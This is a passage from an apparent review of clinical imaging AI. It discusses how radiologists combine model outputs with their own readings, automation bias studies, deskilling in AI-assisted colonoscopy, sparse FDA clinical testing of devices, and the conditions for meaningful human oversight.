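Restricting a network to the regions a clinician would use assumes that those regions contain everything useful, which a study by Pierson and colleagues (2021) gives reason to doubt. They trained a network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of how severe a radiologist would rate their arthritis. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the training data came from 2,877 people and the validation data from 1,295 others.

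Researchers used a neural network to study pain that radiologists' grades of X-rays don't explain. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61 percent better than traditional measures and accounted for racial differences in pain about five times as well. To illustrate the second result, suppose patients in one racial group report pain that is 10 points worse on average than in another. If a gap of 9 points remains between patients with the same radiologist's grade, the grade explains a tenth of the difference. If a gap of only 5 points remains between patients with the same score from the network, the score explains half. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs related to pain that the usual grading misses, and these signs could matter most for patients whose pain doctors have underestimated. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out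 the study because the researchers built the algorithm to remedy a health disparity.

If developers had penalised the network for using anything outside the features radiologists grade, they might have suppressed this signal, though they might not have if the unseen signs lie in the same part of the joint as those features. The researchers did use expert knowledge by also training the network to predict 19 features that radiologists look for. These extra labels didn't stop the network from using other parts of the image.

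Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC above 0.9, including on images from outside collections, although radiologists can't see race in an X-ray. The networks could still do this when the researchers cropped or degraded the images, and no single part of the anatomy explained it. A classifier that used this information could make different errors for different groups, and a radiologist looking at the X-ray would have no way to notice.

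This finding also complicates the knee study. If a knee X-ray reveals race, a network could predict more pain for Black patients by recognising their race, and appear to explain the racial difference in pain without detecting anything wrong with the knee. To rule this out, researchers have to check that the network's score also predicts pain among patients of the same race.

Defenders of guidance can reply that it doesn't have to confine the network to the box a radiologist draws. Developers can make the penalty weak. In *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, accuracy on all three collections was highest at a weight of 0.10 and fell at higher weights. Developers can also penalise only reliance on known artefacts, such as letters on the film or colored patches on the skin, and let the network use the rest of the image. Such limited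 guidance would probably have preserved most of the pain signal.

Milder guidance also misses more misplaced highlighting, as with Locus's penalty. Suppose a heat map has 100 cells, 40 of them on the lungs. The cell with the letter L has a value of 1, each lung cell has 0.02 and the rest have 0. The average is higher inside the lungs (0.02) than outside (0.017), so the penalty is 0, even though 56 percent of the highlighting is on the letter. A penalty aimed at the letter would catch this, but only if someone already knew the letter was a problem.

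Neither kind of guidance would remove information about race, because that information is in the lungs as well as the background of the image. Developers have to check for this kind of hazard by comparing the classifier's errors between groups of patients, since heat maps don't show those differences.

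## How clinicians act on a model's output

In most hospitals that use an imaging classifier, its output goes to a doctor, who writes the final report. That doctor usually had no part in training the model. Whether patients benefit depends on how the doctor combines the output with their own reading of the image, and a more accurate model doesn't guarantee a more accurate report.

### One decision, from first look to report

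A radiologist opens our X-ray and notices that the lower corner of the left lung is slightly blunted. This could be fluid or an old scar, and she puts the chance of an effusion at 30 percent. The model gives an effusion a probability of 0.80, and its heat map highlights the same corner. She can report an effusion, describe it as possible, ask for another image or not mention it.

She can use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, to work out how far the model's 0.80 should move her. Her own estimate of 0.3 gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If 20 percent of the hospital's chest X-rays show an effusion, the usual odds are 0.25. The model's 0.80 gives odds of 4, which is 16 times the usual odds. Multiplying her own odds by 16 gives 6.9, a probability of 87 percent.

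That is too high, because the model based its 0.80 partly on the blunted corner she had already taken into account. If the output multiplies her odds by only 4 once this overlap is removed, she should end at odds of 1.7, or a probability of 63 percent. The heat map makes the mistake easier to make because it looks like confirmation, though it shows only that the model responded to the corner she had already noticed.

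Whether the radiologist improves on the model over many patients depends on how often she overrules it when it is right and how often she overrules it when it is wrong. Suppose the model classifies 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, and the radiologist alone classifies 850 correctly.

| How the radiologist uses the model | Right outputs overruled | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
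| Accepts everything | 0 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 900 |
| Overrules often | 90 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 850 |
| Overrules selectively | 18 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 942 |

A radiologist who often overrules the model corrects 40 of its errors but adds 90 of her own, and ends up no more accurate than she was alone. To beat a model that is right 90 percent of the time, she has to reject its wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects its right ones, because there are nine times as many right ones. If the model is right 98 percent of the time, she has to reject wrong outputs at more than 49 times the rate. Doctors therefore have less opportunity to improve accuracy by overruling better models.

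### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how often doctors correct wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image was a suggested grade that the researchers had set, but that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

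| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

On the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced reader graded about two correctly and a very experienced reader between five and six. The study compared right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap in accuracy between the two may come from the help that right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the study measured responses to supposed advice, not to a product in use. A working product should also make fewer errors than 12 in 40. Doctors could then make fewer mistakes overall but find each of the system's errors harder to catch, because they would seldom see it fail and would have little reason to doubt it.

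Incorrect AI output may mislead radiologists partly by changing where they look. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI failed to flag a cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Warning radiologists to think critically about the output would do little to help them find a cancer they barely looked at.

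False alarms can mislead doctors too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels. In these cases, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Experience clearly did not give full protection in the mammography study, and 30 readings per group are too few to conclude that it did here.

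Incorrect model output has also misled clinicians reading other kinds of image. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable, and a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved results overall but misled readers on hard cases.

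Estimates of automation bias depend on how researchers count it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. But a resident may choose the same wrong answer without any AI, especially on a hard image. To measure how many errors the advice caused, researchers have to subtract the errors that readers make on the same images unaided.

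### Radiologists with a real model's predictions

Studies with planted errors show what can go wrong, but not whether a real model helps on balance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised in 2026). The radiologists read X-rays from 324 Stanford patients under four conditions, with the image alone, with the model's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The model was CheXpert, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

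The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. Statistically combining the model's output with the radiologists' own estimates raised the AUC to 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. When the radiologists could see the model's probabilities, the gap between its estimates and theirs shrank by 18 percent, but their reports were no more accurate on average and took about 4 percent longer. Access to the clinical history, which the model did not receive, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

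The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others, which cancel out. Seeing the model's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was below 0.2 and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists more accurate if they were unsure without it, and less accurate if they were already confident that the finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues described how a radiologist combines the two sources:

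ln(final odds) = b × ln(model's evidence) + d × ln(own odds)

The formula gives the correct answer when b and d both equal 1 and the model's evidence is reduced for overlap. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and did not adjust for overlap. For our X-ray, that version uses the full factor of 16 for the model's evidence and gives 0.26 × ln 16 + 0.88 × ln 0.43, or about −0.02. This corresponds to a probability of 49 percent, compared with the correct answer of 63 percent.

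Giving the model too little weight does no harm in itself, because the doctor's estimate still moves in the right direction, but ignoring the overlap between the model's information and the doctor's own can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist recognises a harmless shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of an effusion at 10 percent. The model gives 0.40, which looks like evidence for an effusion because it is twice the usual rate of 20 percent. If the model often gives 0.40 for such shadows, and only 5 percent of these X-rays really show fluid, the radiologist should lower her estimate to 5 percent, but the fitted formula raises it to 16 percent.

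The researchers estimate that the model's output, taken at face value, pointed the wrong way like this in 22.5 percent of readings. In those readings, the model increased radiologists' error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1 percent of readings where theory predicted a benefit, error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4 percent, it rose by 0.032. Weighted by their share of readings, the three changes nearly cancel out.

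Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists relied on their model too little, while the readers in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study relied on theirs too much. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differed. The radiologists saw a probability for each finding, while the mammography readers saw a finished grade from a product that had just been right ten times in a row. A doctor can also underuse a model in general and still accept some of its mistakes. In both studies, poor output made the readers' answers worse.

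Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should send most cases either to the model alone or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the model's output. If missing a finding is harmful enough, radiologists would still read 51 percent of cases, most of them without the model. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a real X-ray can have several, and only some may need a radiologist. The radiologists in the study also had only an introduction and 50 example cases to learn how the model behaves. Agarwal and colleagues find that it would be best for radiologists to see the model's output in far more cases if they could learn to combine the evidence correctly.

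### Which doctors benefit

In the same experiment, 48 percent of radiologists improved with the model. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked for ways to predict which ones would, analyzing 140 of the radiologists across 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. The range was wider for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, from an increase of 8.9 points to a decrease of 5.6.

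Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from a model. Neither did their accuracy without the model. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between lower accuracy and greater benefit when they measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Chance can produce such a relationship when the same cases are used for both. Suppose two equally good radiologists each read 30 X-rays, and by luck one makes three errors and the other seven. On their next 30 they will probably both make about five. If they get a model in between, it will seem to have helped the one who made seven errors and harmed the one who made three.

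The accuracy of the model's predictions mattered more. The radiologists gained less when the predictions were further from the truth, both overall and for half of the individual findings, so they were not reliably filtering out the model's mistakes.

These results don't contradict the studies with planted errors, in which experience had a protective effect. Beginners may gain more than experts from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, which would make the average effect about the same for both. Reviews of other tasks show no consistent pattern either. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for junior or senior radiologists. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior doctors using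 AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, after adjustment for scan type. AI therefore didn't close the gap, but this comparison doesn't show which group gained more.

Doctors who know their own limits may gain more from using a model's output. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Martin found larger gains among radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy. This is plausible because a doctor who can tell which of her judgements are weak knows when to defer to the model.

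### Whether explanations help

Heat maps helped doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones in one experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Some saw only the AI's assessment, and others also saw a heat map explaining it. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1 percent without heat maps and 83.8 percent with them. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms, with specificity rising from about 68 to 77 percent.

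*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports almost no benefit from adding a heat map to an AI's prediction on brain scans. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans first alone, then with the prediction, then with both the prediction and a heat map. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone and 87.7 percent with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised this to 88.5 percent, a further gain that wasn't statistically significant. They had already considered each scan twice by then, which may have limited the map's effect.

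In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested how 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, responded to correct and incorrect advice from a simulated AI. Each physician read eight chest X-rays. The advice came with either a local explanation, which marked the relevant part of the image, or a global one, which showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8 percent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 percent with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6 percent of the time with local explanations and 26.1 percent with global ones.

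Marking the region therefore made correct advice more useful but did not protect physicians from incorrect advice. At these rates, if a model were right 90 percent of the time, physicians using it would be right 86 percent of the time with local explanations and 79 percent with global ones. They would do better with local explanations, but still worse than the model alone.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) examined a more systematic kind of error. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time, and the table shows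 the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most participants were not radiologists, who might make better use of a suspicious map. Even so, the results give hospitals no reason to rely on heat maps as a safeguard against a biased model.

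Explanations seem to affect clinicians' trust more consistently than they affect accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven imaging studies. Four found more trust with explanations, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. More trust helps only if doctors are still willing to reject the model's output when it is wrong, and asking them whether an explanation increased their trust can't measure that.

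The explanations that doctors like best may not expose the most errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed users of a system that estimates how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted explanations that followed clinical reasoning, though these took more mental effort. Explanations of individual lesions helped them spot local mistakes but not errors in how the system derived a stage from the lesions. An abstract display of the system's overall logic often undermined trust, but users also lost confidence when it revealed these staging errors, as they should if the display is to work as a safeguard.

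### Editing a draft report

Newer systems write a whole draft report, which changes the doctor's task from composing to editing. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), Acosta and colleagues gave three radiologists either a standard template or a simulated AI draft, and deliberately inserted one to three errors into half of the drafts. With the drafts, average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant change in clinically important errors. With only three readers, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors.

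In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied AI-generated drafts in routine use at an American hospital network. They examined nearly 24,000 X-ray reports, half of them written with a draft. Reporting took an average of 160 seconds with a draft and 189 seconds without. Reviewers compared 800 of the reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues found no time saving when radiologists received only probabilities, likely because the radiologists had more to consider and just as much to write.

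A draft report can also cause automation bias. If the draft omits an effusion, nothing in the text prompts the radiologist to look for one.

### Reading first and seeing the model's output afterwards

A common proposal is to hide the model's output until the doctor has recorded an opinion. The doctor then has to search the whole image, and a wrong suggestion can't shape the first impression. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record provisional answers first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first didn't make the reading take longer.

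Reading the image first therefore seems to make doctors rely less on the model, whether it is right or wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 X-rays, they would overrule more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. Whether they would also produce more correct reports depends on how good the model is. Reading first makes more sense with a weak model, or one that misses findings a careful reader would see, than with a model that is much better than the doctor.

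Other studies also had clinicians read cases first without the model and then with it, with mixed results. The neurosurgeons gained five percentage points when they saw the prediction after their own reading. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75.4 percent of readings without AI and 78.3 percent in a later session with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Thirty-five of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study read 50 cases without the model and then again with it.

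These studies don't compare the two orders directly, and a second reading can help even without AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second reading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) left six weeks between readings of the same mammograms, which reduces the influence of memory, but the session with AI always came second. Half of their mammograms came from women with cancer, far more than in screening, and readers who expect cancer may treat both the image and the AI's marks differently.

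In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested three other measures: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment included rough versions of all three. Radiologists saw probabilities, received training on the model and had to pass a comprehension test, and some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. The model still didn't improve their average accuracy, and the bonus made no significant difference to its effect. This suggests that a hospital shouldn't expect much from displaying a percentage and running one training session. The measures could still help in other forms, since the experiment tested a bonus rather than professional responsibility, and short training rather than months of feedback.

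All of these measures also require that the doctor has enough time to read the image properly, which the next section discusses.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Reader studies last hours or weeks, so they can't show what happens to doctors who work with AI every day. The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the software was on.

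The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed them in both periods. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4 percent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

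This was an observational study, and the two groups of patients came from different months. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed places for patients on the waiting list. The centers performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Doctors may also have been more hurried in the second period, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths.

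The study's results with AI suggest that more than the doctors' skill had changed. In the second period, colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 22.4 percent without AI in the same months and 28.4 percent for the same doctors before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit if using it makes doctors worse when they work without it. But detection would also be lower both with and without AI if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

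The decline didn't extend to the most dangerous growths. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per patient before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, so they are only weak reassurance. The centers with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, which could partly be regression to the mean. The same effect can make AI seem to help weaker radiologists.

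Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less watchful after getting used to the system's alerts. Budzyń and colleagues favor a similar explanation and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking the growths. If attention is the problem, it may return once doctors know that the software is off, without the retraining that a lost skill would need. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about concluding that AI alone caused a loss of skill.

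By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time. Both learning and deskilling are possible, since software that marks growths a doctor would have missed can teach the doctor what to look for or save them the effort of looking. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for periods with and without AI in random order. Such trials would separate the effect of the software from changes in patients and workload.

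## Where clinicians are missing from development, testing and daily review

A hospital can install an imaging model that no clinician helped design and nobody tested with clinicians, then rely on a busy radiologist to catch its mistakes. Research papers and regulators' documents show roughly how often clinicians are missing from development and testing. There is much less evidence about daily review, even though the claim that human oversight often fails depends on that evidence.

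### Clinicians in development

For *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021) searched three databases for papers from January 2012 to July 2021 and reviewed the 68 that presented and evaluated an imaging model designed to be understandable to users.

| What the 68 studies reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Clinicians and engineers on the same team | 33 |
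| Who the intended users were | 30 |
| A design that drew on clinical knowledge or guidelines | 28 |
| A test with the intended users | 3 |
| Research into users' needs before building the model | 0 |

Developers might research users' needs by watching radiologists at work or showing them sketches of the planned display. For our X-ray, developers might assume that a radiologist wants a heat map over the effusion, when she would rather see last week's X-ray beside today's.

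No paper reported such conversations, though some developers may have had them without writing them up. Authorship is also a rough measure of involvement, since a radiologist on the author list may have shaped the design or only supplied the images. In these papers, 39 percent of the teams with clinicians drew on clinical knowledge, compared with 44 percent of the teams without them.

The three tests with users were small. Eight radiologists tried to predict a model's diagnosis from its explanations, 14 pathologists rated a decision support tool, and one dermatologist helped an algorithm group images. Neither of the first two tests measured whether the explanations improved doctors' diagnoses. Forty of the 68 teams instead presented highlighted images or ranked features with their own comments, which can't show whether an explanation is useful to a doctor.

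The review ends in July 2021, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. Some later projects did involve clinicians, such as the six ear doctors who corrected MEDebiaser's maps, but these are too few to establish a trend. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are hard to recruit for repeated tests. They suggest that teams without access to users at least start from published clinical guidelines and state how much evidence they have that their design suits its users.

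### Clinicians in testing

A test with clinicians measures the decisions they make using a device, not just the model's accuracy on its own. Clinicians' accuracy with the device can differ greatly from the model's, as it did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

Most of the available counts come from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and publishes a summary for most of them. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) examined the summaries for 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials and publications on devices from every specialty up to December 2025. Hayes (2025) describes a third count, of 903 devices,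 in the news report *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*.

| Evidence found | Devices covered | Number with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study available at clearance | 903, all specialties | 505 (56%) | Hayes |
| Clinical testing | 717, radiology | 208 (29%) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| Testing with a person using the device | 717, radiology | 56 (8%) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
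| Prospective testing | 717, radiology | 33 (5%) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| All three of these kinds of testing | 717, radiology | 6 (0.8%) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| Registered trial | 1,059, radiology | 3 (0.3%) | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
| Trial of patient outcomes | 1,357, all specialties | 3 (0.2%) | Abulibdeh and colleagues |

In prospective testing, researchers plan the test before collecting the cases, instead of using stored images. Patient outcomes include death, serious illness and quality of life. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found across all specialties, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit.

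The low numbers partly reflect how devices reach the market. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by June 2024, 97 percent of them through its 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. A new effusion detector could qualify by comparison with an older detector, which may have qualified the same way. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that this pathway doesn't require independent clinical data on performance or safety.

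The gap between 56 and 29 percent probably reflects different definitions of a clinical study and different sets of devices. Companies may also leave tests out of their summaries, so the counts may be too low. The 717 radiology devices include general image processing tools as well as classifiers, and a test with radiologists matters less for some of these devices. Testing with clinicians may be more common for cancer devices. One study of cancer devices found that 31, or 21 percent, had reported such tests, according to the blog Biomedical Observer (2026).

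There are probably more trials in radiology than the three registered ones that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. They took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university ran after the device was on sale. The "3 actually tested" in their title refers only to what their search found. They also note that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see, so a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that its oversight was poor.

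Randomised trials are rare in other counts too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared through 2023, lists only six. A trial of patient outcomes would be a lot to require for software that measures the width of the heart. A reader study is much cheaper, so it is harder to excuse that only 8 percent of devices were tested with a person.

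### Evidence on daily review

Once a model is in use, a hospital could directly measure how its doctors review the output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists data the hospital could record, including edits, overrides, acceptances and the actions that follow. The hospital could also log how long each X-ray was open before the radiologist signed the report.

An override rate alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two radiologists each overrule 50. One overrules 40 wrong outputs and 10 right ones, which leaves 20 errors in the final reports. The other overrules 50 at random, of which only two or three are likely to be wrong, which leaves about 95 errors. Both have an override rate of 5 percent. To tell them apart, the hospital needs an audit in which someone establishes the right answer without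 seeing the model's output.

Huang and colleagues found that AI drafts saved time without a loss of accuracy. This is one of the few measurements from routine work, and it is fairly reassuring. But the times cover the whole report, so they don't show how long the radiologists spent checking the draft or how many of its errors they caught.

The evidence that review is often a formality is more indirect. Experiments on automation bias show that doctors can miss a model's errors, but not how often this happens in an ordinary department. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025) draws on workshops and observation in hospitals. Its finding that not all clinicians can rebut an AI system's output is qualitative, and it gives no rate.

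In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) analysed 64 Reddit threads, mostly from nursing communities. Their findings on AI-written documents came mainly from four threads, in which people said that drafting was faster but that they had to check sources and correct the text. The researchers couldn't verify who the contributors were, and they didn't observe any reviews or time them.

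Reviews of neighboring fields also report gaps in the evidence. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* reports little direct evidence on over-reliance in gynecologic cancer care. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found no study that evaluated accountability for AI errors or compensation for the people affected.

The case that oversight fails in daily review in radiology departments rests mainly on argument and anecdote. There are good reasons to think that oversight sometimes fails, but the claim that it often does is inferred from experiments and working conditions rather than from a measured rate.

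### The argument that oversight becomes symbolic

In a *Lancet* viewpoint in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh, who led the count of 1,357 devices, and other colleagues argued more broadly against relying on human oversight. According to *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), they argue that human review often "collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" and reassures people more than it protects them.

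A biased model can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, while a biased doctor affects only her own patients. This wider reach makes the model's errors more serious, but it is not by itself evidence that doctors fail to catch them.

A single reviewer may also be unable to see harm to a particular group, especially one defined by several characteristics at once, such as age, sex and race. Suppose a model misses 5 percent of effusions in most patients but 20 percent in very old women with small chests. A radiologist who sees 500 patients with effusions a year might see ten from this group. She should expect two misses among them instead of 0.5, but even at the usual 5 percent rate, chance would produce two or more in about 9 percent of years. She has little reason to suspect a pattern, even if she catches both errors. Across 50 such radiologists, there would be 500 patients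 from this group and about 100 misses instead of 25, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

The last reason is that working conditions prevent clinicians from questioning outputs properly. In many poorer countries, they have very large numbers of patients and little time or equipment. According to the *Lancet* paper, relying on a person who is always available to check is unrealistic there, and possibly more dangerous than not relying on one. Of all the reasons, this one is the most directly relevant to whether review works, but it also depends most on evidence from daily practice.

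The viewpoint proposes treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II similarly argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation and use it safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

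### Four conditions for real oversight

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four things a reviewer needs. Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene.

A radiologist has 360 minutes to read 120 chest X-rays, or three minutes each. Her hospital installs a model that drafts reports and, expecting it to save time, raises her list to 180 X-rays, which leaves two minutes each. If checking a draft properly takes two and a half minutes, the list requires 450 minutes, so she is 90 minutes short. She can check 144 X-rays properly and sign the other 36 unchecked, or rush all of them.

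One of the drafts reports a pleural effusion, which the model gave a probability of 0.80. To judge that number, she needs to know how often the model raises false alarms and which kinds of image it does badly on. She may not learn this from training. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The AI company trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 cases with the correct answers, which was meant to match the training users would get in practice. If a model is wrong in 5 percent of cases, 100 examples contain about five errors, which is too few to learn where it tends to fail.

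A radiologist decides that a shadow is a scar, not fluid. She has the authority to change the model's draft, but her department requires a written reason and a colleague's agreement whenever someone overrules the model. Accepting the draft takes one click. Because her list is already too long, the rule discourages her from changing the draft.

She changes the report anyway. If the model has already alerted the emergency department, a doctor there may be preparing to drain fluid that doesn't exist, so she must also be able to stop the alert. And if this is the third scar the model has called an effusion this week, correcting one report won't help her colleagues' patients. Atiku and colleagues distinguish authority over a single output from authority over the system, and recommend that reports of repeated errors go to a named person who has a duty to respond.

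Atiku and colleagues add that these conditions depend on the task. A radiologist may confirm a large effusion in seconds but need several minutes to rule out a faint nodule, so two minutes can be plenty for the first task but far too short for the second. Hospitals can use the conditions to find a review step that can't work, but Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that meeting them doesn't guarantee that review will work.

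### The case for review and for monitoring the whole system

Doctors catch some errors, even in experiments designed to mislead them, such as Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study. An imperfect check can still be useful, provided doctors don't overrule more correct outputs than wrong ones. A radiologist who reads the whole image can also notice findings the model was never trained to detect.

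*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3 percent of patients considered it necessary for a doctor to oversee AI during endoscopy. This preference is a reason to improve oversight before abandoning it, though it doesn't show that oversight works.

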